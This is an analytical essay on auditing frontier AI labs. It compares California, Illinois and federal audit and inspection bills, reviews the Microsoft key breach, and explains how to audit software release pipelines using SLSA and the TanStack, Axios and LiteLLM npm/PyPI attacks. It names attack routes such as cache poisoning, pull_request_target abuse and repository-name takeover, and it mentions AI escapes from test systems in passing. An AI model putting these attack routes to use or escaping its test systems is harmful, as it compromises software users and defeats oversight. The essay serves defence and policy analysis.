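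Legislators weakened SB 813 considerably before it became law. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the August 24 amendments, which removed the planned state commission and the instructions to write state safety standards, but still called the framework premature. To encourage developers to volunteer, an earlier draft would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over harm proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This change removed an incentive to volunteer, though Brundage and colleagues had warned against granting broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits.

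AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a lab follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify. A private review of the lab's npm publishing rules to reassure customers might not, so the law may not cover some pipeline audits.

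An auditor's report must list each deficiency, suggest repairs where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the access the company gave the auditor. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the client, had a material role in its subject within the past 12 months.

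Those rules fall short of the paper's in two ways. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law restricts them only while the audit lasts. The agency can investigate complaints and strike auditors off the register, but the law doesn't set up routine inspections of their work. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead of most of these requirements.

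Fox-Sowell reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes rules on auditor access, record keeping and publishing results. Developers must also maintain a framework that covers cybersecurity, internal governance and catastrophic risks. An auditor could treat the release pipeline as part of cybersecurity, but a less thorough one could focus on whether the model helps with weapons and barely check how the company publishes code.

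The coalition's other two states are California and Virginia, where a 2026 law orders a study of how to license AI auditors. New York is not a member, and its RAISE Act relies on disclosure, much as California's SB 53 does. Illinois has moved well ahead of California, where legislators deleted an audit duty from SB 53 that would not have started until 2030 anyway, according to the Legislature's analysis of late changes to the bill.

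The ASSURE Act would require developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state of California, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, and would face tighter deadlines for reporting incidents. Embedding is one of the methods that Brundage and colleagues suggest for the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need, and they note that American regulators already use it at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. Because the state would assign the evaluators, labs could not choose friendly ones.

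In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He endorses it on the expectation that its drafters will fix some technical problems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor. Even if the bill passes, Congress could block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

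## The case for government inspection

An independent auditor who finds that a lab skipped its release tests can write a critical report, but can't stop the release. The auditor also can't make the lab hand over records the contract doesn't cover. Supporters of government inspection think that someone needs both powers, and that only a public body can properly hold them.

Rep. Sara Jacobs of California said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Sen. Adam Schiff, also of California, compares AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

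### Powers that auditors lack

A private auditor's access normally comes from a contract, so the lab has a say in what the auditor sees. A statute can give a government inspector the right to enter an office, copy build logs and question staff, with penalties for anyone who refuses or lies. These powers matter most for hosted models, because outsiders can learn little about them from public evidence. A law can give some of the same rights to private auditors, as the early version of SB 53 would have done, but a government still has to enforce them.

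Taxpayers pay a government inspector, so a lab can't threaten to hire someone more lenient. Brundage and colleagues have no settled answer to this problem for private auditors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must do the checking at first because no private market for it exists yet. Under its proposal, approved private firms could gradually take over if a healthy market develops, but the government would always keep the authority to act.

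Intelligence agencies may know about threats that they can't discuss with a private firm. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence among the federal capabilities that no company can replicate, along with secure computing environments and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Suppose an agency learned that foreign spies had recruited someone at a small firm whose software library several labs use. A government inspector with a security clearance could check the labs' records on that library first, while a private auditor who didn't know about the plot might never check them.

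The power to stop a release is probably the hardest of these powers to give to a private firm, because the firm would be deciding whether a very valuable product could be released without having a public mandate to do so. Even a government needs rules for using this power. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model, to be used only when a developer breaks clear standards or a system poses substantial risks to the public.

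### Three bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed compulsory government testing. Their bill would have required the most powerful AI developers to submit models to a Department of Energy programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals of December 2026. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ over who would do the testing.

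| Proposal | Who would examine models | Control over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, published in November |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval required before release | Announced December 3 |
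| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft, published December 2 |

Only the SAFE AI Act would establish full government inspection. Its evaluators would work inside the labs and test models both before company staff could use them and before public release. That would cover the internal models that Brundage and colleagues worry an examiner may miss. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the bill's only Republican sponsor.

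The other two bills would combine private examiners with government powers. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original, bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would also have let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment by emergency order (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). The July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. Trahan's November revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

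It is less clear how far these bills would reach into a release pipeline. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act included cybersecurity standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). But neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions code packages, signing keys or outside software suppliers. An evaluator working inside a lab might well notice engineers skipping reviews, but the regulator's standards would determine whether checking for this was part of the evaluator's job.

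Approval before release also works better for new models than for routine software updates. A regulator could hardly approve every weekly release of a tool such as Gemini CLI. For hosted models, a licensing law has to specify whether a lab needs new approval to relax a safety filter on an already approved model.

### Early access and unpublished rules

The executive branch had begun checking models before Congress took up these bills. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a review of up to 30 days before release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, called this an important step. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement.

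Within two weeks, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI then began launching GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

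The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this established a practice of government approval for frontier models. It doubts that OpenAI's cooperation was entirely voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare also describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

Members of both parties asked the Commerce Department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied to Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, senators were still asking which officials made such decisions and under what legal authority (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked whether the administration would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. Such controls might force a lab that can't check every user's nationality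 to restrict everyone. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

The episode supports part of the case for government inspection, because the government took a model off the market within days, which no auditor could have done. But a lab can't prepare a release to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. The MONITOR Act would require approval openly, by statute, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration already does.

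The White House also relies on private checks. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Trust but verify

A less intrusive approach lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach and advises California on how to apply it through SB 53.

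The argument starts from an "evidence dilemma." If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the public may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them choose their methods but requires them to disclose information about the risks. Public bodies then verify these disclosures, and lawmakers can write stricter rules once they know more.

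Inspection requires more of the government than the published commitments that John Bailey favors, because someone has to test the labs' claims. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Legislators removed annual audits from SB 53, which left California with a much weaker basis for verifying the labs' claims than for trusting them.

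### The Microsoft investigation

The United States has tried something close to a public inspection of a technology company's security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created by executive order in 2021, brought together officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

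In May and June 2023, a group that the US Cyber Safety Review Board linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group had obtained a 2016 Microsoft key used to sign the tokens that services accept as proof that a user has logged in, so it could forge those tokens. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to get into business and government accounts too.

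Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It replaced these keys by hand, but in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. The board also found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked.

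The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online was preventable, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft had suggested that the signing key used in the intrusion probably leaked through a file recording a system crash. It later told the board that this account was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

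Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and said it had moved its signing keys into protected hardware that replaces them automatically. It also gave more customers free access to detailed logs. These changes can't all be attributed to the report, since Microsoft had announced its main security programme in November 2023 and officials had pressed for the free logs before the board began its review.

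The board's review of Microsoft is good evidence that a public investigation can find faults in how a company manages its keys. It is weaker evidence for compulsory access, because the board could not issue subpoenas and depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The review also began after the damage was done, and the board published its findings more than nine months after the State Department noticed the intrusion. A routine inspection might have found the old key sooner, but only if the inspector had asked for a list of active keys and their ages.

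In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, so the board could not finish that investigation or check whether Microsoft had kept its promises.

### Expertise, politics and speed

Frontier labs can pay far more than a government agency, so inspectors may know less than the people they inspect. The problem would be worse if an agency had to test every model on a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models before release, but developers could ship if it didn't finish in time. Under such a rule, if CAISI had too few staff, models could be released before it finished testing them.

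There are only about five frontier labs, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private profession. Private auditors would need the same scarce experts as government inspectors. They would also face the same scientific difficulties, including little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. People in this field also change employers often. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency services office, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

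Political pressure is the more serious objection. An official who can block a product can use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the government, or to spare a favored one. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the act's July version let the commerce secretary appoint the chief regulator without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries of commerce need. The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows the opposite danger, that a government may stop investigating.

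Advocates can reply that a body created by statute is harder to abolish than one created by executive order, and that published standards and a right of appeal would make favoritism easier to expose. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. These protections would help, but they wouldn't stop a hostile administration from leaving posts empty. That is a good reason to have private auditors as well, since no single official could dismiss them all.

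The last complaint is that governments are slow. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic three days after the release of Fable 5, and the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Writing good standards takes longer, but embedded evaluators could at least start collecting evidence before the standards were complete.

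### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lab's own engineers will usually catch a bad release, and whether the company will tell people when they don't. Defenders of company checks assume both. These assumptions can be checked against the leaks, faulty updates and escapes from test systems of 2025 and 2026, by looking at whether the labs found the problems themselves and whether they disclosed them before a law or a journalist forced them to.

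The case for independent auditors depends on how much an outsider can prove from a lab's records, and on whether an audit would have caught the faults that caused real incidents. It also depends on whether auditors find problems that staff missed, and whether giving them access gives attackers another route to the lab's secrets.

The case for government inspection is strongest where labs withhold evidence from auditors they invited or keep releasing models after an auditor has warned them. If labs generally open their records and fix the problems auditors find, inspectors would add less, and the risk of political misuse would weigh more heavily against inspection.

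## What can an audit of a release pipeline prove?

Each stage of a release produces its own records, and an auditor can prove only what those records and the finished files support. A developer auditing its own pipeline can check the stages in order, starting with the source code. An outside auditor can do the same but has to ask the company for much of the evidence.

### Source, dependencies and build

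For the source code, the auditor checks whether one person acting alone could have put code into the release. GitHub lets a team protect a branch (a separate line of development within a project) so that every change to it needs a second person's approval. The auditor needs the approval record for each change, the protection settings, and the history of those settings, because the team may have switched the rule on after the release.

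The usual fault in a branch protection rule is an exception to it. Administrators may be able to bypass the rule, or a release may come from a branch it doesn't cover. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from short-lived branches on June 1, 2026. Protection on the main branch didn't prevent this because the attacker didn't need to change that branch.

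The auditor checks whether the build used the dependencies, or outside code, that the team had chosen. The best evidence is a lock file, which lists each dependency's exact version and its hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge. The auditor compares the lock file with the build log. A list of version numbers alone is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether the files are the right ones.

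Many projects fetch the newest version of each package they depend on. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. The AI company FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the malicious versions.

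A software bill of materials lists every component in a finished product. If a library turns out to be malicious, staff can search these lists to find which releases contain it. A list generated from the source code before the build may miss anything the build adds. A team can also set a waiting period of a day or more after a new version of a component is published before its builds can use it.

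The build stage is harder to audit because the auditor must determine whether anything other than the approved source and settings could have changed the result. The auditor reads the build instructions and logs, and checks that each build starts on a clean machine. A common fault is a shared cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time. If a job that runs a stranger's code can write to the cache, and the release build later reads from it, the stranger can alter the release without changing the source.

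Until June 2026, GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, gave some jobs that outsiders could trigger write access to the main branch's cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that such jobs would get read-only access. An auditor who samples older releases still has to check how each project used the cache.

The auditor should also look for `pull_request_target`, a setting that starts a job with the project's own privileges when an outsider proposes a change. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces several severe attacks to it and concludes that nobody should use it.

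### Signing, contents and publication

At the signing stage, the auditor needs to know whether code running inside the build could reach the signing key. The evidence includes the key's storage location, the list of jobs that may use it, and a log of every signature. A signature that matches no known release is a serious warning. Teams often give signing rights to the job that runs their tests, which is a mistake because tests run a lot of outside code.

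Many projects no longer store a permanent key or password for publishing. Under npm's trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow (a file of build instructions) may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). An old token is therefore useless to a thief, but malicious code inside the workflow can still use the current one.

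Checking a package's contents is much simpler. The auditor opens the published archive and compares its files with an approved list. Anyone can open the archive without the company's help. Problems arise when a team's packaging rules include every file that isn't explicitly excluded, because a new type of file is then published unless somebody remembers to exclude it. In March 2026, this kind of mistake released a debugging file that exposed the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code.

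At publication, the auditor checks who approved the release and whether anyone could have published without that approval. With npm's staged publishing, the workflow uploads a package, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it. The maintainer must log in separately with a second factor, such as a code or hardware key. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can't approve a package until npm has finished scanning it for malware.

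GitHub recommends that projects let their workflows stage packages but not publish them directly. But an auditor has to list every publishing configuration, because a package can now have several and npm accepts a release that matches any of them. A forgotten configuration that allows direct publishing would make the stricter ones pointless. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that trusted and staged publishing are still optional and projects have adopted them unevenly.

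The team should also receive an alert whenever an unplanned version appears. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) examined an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and compared npm's public records for two versions. The genuine version 1.14.0 had come from GitHub through trusted publishing. The malicious 1.14.1 came directly from a maintainer's personal account, whose email address had changed. An automatic comparison of the two records could have raised an alarm as soon as 1.14.1 appeared.

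### Rebuilding the file

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same file, byte for byte. An independent party can rebuild a reproducible package on its own machines after publication. If the new file differs from the published one, something outside the source affected one of the builds.

Comparing a rebuild with the original release takes preparation, because many builds include the current time or list files in an unpredictable order. A developer has to remove such variations before a mismatch is useful evidence of a problem. A rebuild is also of little use if it reads from the same contaminated cache as the original build.

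Comparing the published package with its source would have caught the LiteLLM attack. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the library's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so an auditor who read only the source would have found nothing. FutureSearch points out that neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub.

Outsiders can rebuild a tool only if they have its source code. For a closed-source tool, the lab would have to give an auditor the source and enough of its build system to repeat the build. Even if the rebuilt tool matched the released one exactly, that wouldn't show that the source was safe, since a rebuild would reproduce any sabotage in the source.

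### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a common way to describe some of these protections. Its Build Track grades the evidence about how a file came from its source. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

- At Build Level 1, the package has a provenance record of who built it, by what process and from what source. The record helps to catch mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the source, but it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge.
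- Build Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the record itself. Users can then detect tampering that happened after the build.
- Build Level 3 requires a hardened service, which prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the steps that the project's developers write. This protects against tampering during the build.

A lab could reach Level 1 by building on an engineer's laptop, as long as the build automatically writes a provenance record. Level 2 moves the build to a service such as GitHub Actions, so the engineer can no longer simply edit the record. At Level 3, even an engineer who controls the build instructions shouldn't be able to forge the record.

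A separate Source Track, which returned to the standard in version 1.2, grades the evidence about how each change entered the source. Level 2 requires a preserved history and provenance for changes, Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the project's technical controls, and Level 4 adds review by a second person. Under SLSA, the repository's owner decides the normal process, and users can check whether a particular version meets their own standards. A package can have a high Build Level and a poor source process, because a secure build service will compile code that nobody reviewed.

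### A test for each file

A developer can combine all these checks into an acceptance test. Before approving or installing a file, the developer would require that:

1. The file's hash matches the one in its provenance attestation, and the attestation has a valid signature.
2. The attestation names the expected repository, workflow and branch.
3. A second person approved every source change since the last accepted release.
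4. The build used only the dependencies in the lock file, and each had passed the waiting period or fixed a known security flaw.
5. The build service met SLSA Build Level 3.
6. The build finished successfully, and its own publishing step uploaded the file.
7. The package contains only approved files and declares only approved dependencies.
8. An authorised person separately approved the release.
9. An independent rebuild gave the same file, if the build is reproducible.

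Most software that people install today would fail this test, often because nobody has collected the evidence. Applying the test to a real attack is still useful because it shows which conditions matter most.

### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The malware stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attack also affected OpenAI.

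The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. TanStack used the `pull_request_target` setting, so the proposal started a job that ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges. That code placed altered files in the shared cache. Almost eight hours later, an ordinary release build loaded those files. They read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

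The malicious packages met the first two conditions. Their attestations had valid signatures and correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. The packages would probably also have met the condition on source review, because the attacker's code never entered the main branch. The release builds started when a maintainer merged ordinary fixes.

The packages failed most of the other conditions. TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes a 2.3-megabyte script that was missing from the packages' declared list of files. The packages also had an extra dependency that npm fetched directly from GitHub. Nobody had approved the releases, and TanStack's settings didn't require anyone to. A clean rebuild would have produced different files.

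The builds' failed status was another clear sign. The malware accidentally broke TanStack's tests, so both builds failed and the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed builds would have caught this within minutes, but that standard tools for verifying provenance don't check a build's status.

TanStack had no such alert. Outside researchers found the malware within about half an hour of the first upload. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), TanStack admitted that the attack might have lasted longer if the malware hadn't broken the tests. TanStack has since switched off its build caches, removed the dangerous setting and locked the tools its workflows use to exact versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

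An auditor who checked only that every release had a valid attestation would have approved these packages. That mistake is realistic at AAL-1, where the auditor mainly compares a company's documents with public evidence. An AAL-2 auditor who examined the workflow before the attack would have had a good chance of finding the `pull_request_target` setting, because security specialists had warned about it for years.

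### Why Level 3 would have blocked this route

Several reports said the TanStack packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The signatures were genuine, but the build service behind them didn't provide the isolation that Level 3 requires.

Level 3 isolation would have stopped the attacker at the cache, because it forbids one build from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses. It also keeps the signing secrets out of reach of the build steps. Malicious code that entered the release build some other way, such as through a sabotaged dependency, therefore couldn't have taken the signing identity from memory. It might still have altered the package, and the service would then have signed an accurate record of how the compromised package was built.

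SLSA has an interest in showing that its standard didn't fail, but its case is convincing. Its rule against poisoned caches dates from version 1.0 in 2023, three years before the attack.

Even at Level 3, an attacker could use the same `pull_request_target` setting to steal other passwords, because SLSA doesn't cover whether a project's workflow settings are safe. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow that its own developers can't change, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow instead.

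### What no attestation can show

A provenance attestation can't show that the source was free of sabotage, that the dependencies were safe, or that the code that ran was the code the developers meant to run. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September.

A buyer therefore has to decide in advance what a good attestation should contain. The Red Hat packages also had valid provenance, but it recorded a build from an unexpected branch. Checking the branch, and not just the signature, could have exposed the attack.

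Even the repository's name can be misleading. In June 2026 Bloom Security told GitHub, which owns npm, about a flaw in trusted publishing. npm identified an approved repository by its owner and name, such as "smith/parser", and did not check the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If Smith renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish new versions of Smith's package. Zorz notes that these versions would also have carried a valid attestation.

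Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It tested the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether criminals used it. GitHub confirmed the report within three days but didn't announce a change until October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

npm now ties a configuration to the repository's permanent identity when the project first publishes with it, and a configuration that nobody has used expires after 48 hours. GitHub's statement left open whether this also protects configurations that projects had used before the change. For those packages, an auditor should compare the permanent number as well as the name.

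### How long to wait for new versions

A waiting period relies on someone else finding the malware first. This doesn't require other users to become victims, because security companies scan new packages without installing them on machines that matter. Waiting also works against a malicious package with a perfect attestation.

Three attacks from the spring of 2026 suggest how long the wait should be. The last two columns show how much of the waiting period would have been left when the registry removed the malicious version.

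| Malicious release | Time available | Left of a one-day wait | Left of a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios 1.14.1 | 3 h 19 min | 20 h 41 min | 68 h 41 min |
| LiteLLM, by PyPI's figures | 2 h 32 min | 21 h 28 min | 69 h 28 min |
| LiteLLM, by FutureSearch's figures | 46 min | 23 h 14 min | 71 h 14 min |
| TanStack | Several hours; exact time unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Datadog Security Labs reports that Axios 1.14.1 was published at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and removed at about 03:40. PyPI and FutureSearch disagree about how long LiteLLM's malicious versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads, and FutureSearch reports about 47,000. A one-day waiting period would have been long enough under either account of how long the versions were available.

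A one-day wait is less certain to have helped in the TanStack case, because the maintainers couldn't delete most of the packages themselves. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff, which added hours. TanStack began marking the versions as deprecated at about 21:00 UTC, but npm still installs deprecated packages after showing a warning. TanStack published a security advisory at about 21:30, almost 22 hours before a one-day wait would have ended, so a build that checked for advisories could have detected the danger in time.

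On these figures, a three-day wait would have blocked few, if any, attacks that a one-day wait missed. The longer wait offers more protection against attacks that take longer to notice. But neither would have stopped the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, because the backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks.

Waiting also delays repairs. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a library, waiting one or three days to install the fix leaves the software exposed for that much longer. Update tools reduce this exposure by exempting security fixes from the wait. PyPI, which uses three days as its example, notes that two common tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default. The exemption works only if an advisory identifies the release as a security fix, so a repair that a maintainer publishes without one is still delayed.

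A sensible policy might be to wait one day before installing ordinary updates, install announced security fixes at once, and have a person review any other urgent update. A lab could wait longer on the machines that build and sign its releases, because one bad library there could reach every customer. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update.

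Some programmers think delays are a poor substitute for having authors sign their packages. InfoQ quotes a reply that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well." This is a good objection if the build system can use the signing key. An author who kept a key on separate hardware could have withheld a signature from the TanStack releases, but that would have protected users only if their tools refused unsigned packages.

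The newest version of npm's own tool, version 12, also reduces the danger. By default, it doesn't run a package's installation scripts or fetch dependencies directly from GitHub, and the TanStack malware relied on the tool doing both.

### Hashing and signing a model

A large model's weights usually fill many files, and a lab can sign them all with one signature on a list of their hashes, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this. Anyone who later loads the model can recompute the hashes, and a change to even one of its billions of numbers will produce a mismatch.

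The lab should check the hashes whenever it moves the weights, for example from the training cluster to storage and then to the servers that run the model for customers. Compressing or further training a model produces new weights with new hashes, so each of these steps needs its own signed record listing the hashes of its input and output files. Without that record, an auditor can't trace the compressed version that customers use back to the model that the safety team tested.

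A model can also have a bill of materials. It would list the training data, code, starting weights and main settings, with a hash for each item where possible. The list would help a lab find every model it had trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned, meaning someone had planted harmful examples in it.

As with other software, a valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. An auditor can read source code and look for a backdoor, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way. The signed hash also doesn't cover the system prompt or the safety filters around the model, so the lab has to version and sign those separately.

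### Why a model can rarely be rebuilt

An independent rebuild is a strong check on ordinary software, but it mostly doesn't work for large models. The most obvious obstacle is cost. Building a command-line tool may take minutes, while training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even if a lab paid for a second training run, it would probably get different weights. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order. The lab can record both, but it has less control over the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

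A computer that keeps only three digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split each sum among many processors that may finish in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

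A mismatch between two training runs of a frontier model would be expected, so it wouldn't be evidence of tampering. Long runs stop and restart when chips fail, and engineers sometimes change the settings partway through. Two runs of a small model can sometimes match if they use identical hardware and carefully chosen software.

An auditor can instead check part of the run. Labs save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded data and settings, and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. A large gap would suggest that the records were wrong or incomplete. A close match would support the lab's account of that stretch only. The auditor would have to choose the stretch at random so that the lab couldn't prepare one in advance.

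### Who can check what

Outsiders can verify much more when a lab publishes its source code and weights. TanStack is open source, so researchers could examine its workflows, build results and packages without asking permission.

| Stage | What any outsider can check | What an auditor needs access to check | What the developer can also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source changes | Public changes and approvals, if the source is open | Private reviews, past settings, and who can bypass the rules | Block a change before it enters the main branch |
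| Dependencies | Dependencies that the package declares | Whether the private build log matches the lock file | Hold back new versions |
| Build | Attestations, and the workflows of open projects | Isolation, cache permissions and private logs | Stop a suspicious build |
| Signing | Whether a signature is valid | Where the keys are, what can use them, and the signature log | Receive an alert at each use |
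| Package contents | The published files | The approved file list and any exceptions to it | Inspect the files before publication |
| Publication | Release times, and often the publishing account | Approval records and every permitted publishing route | Reject a staged release |
| Rebuild | Whether an open-source tool rebuilds to the same file | The same for a closed-source tool | Rebuild every release on separate machines |
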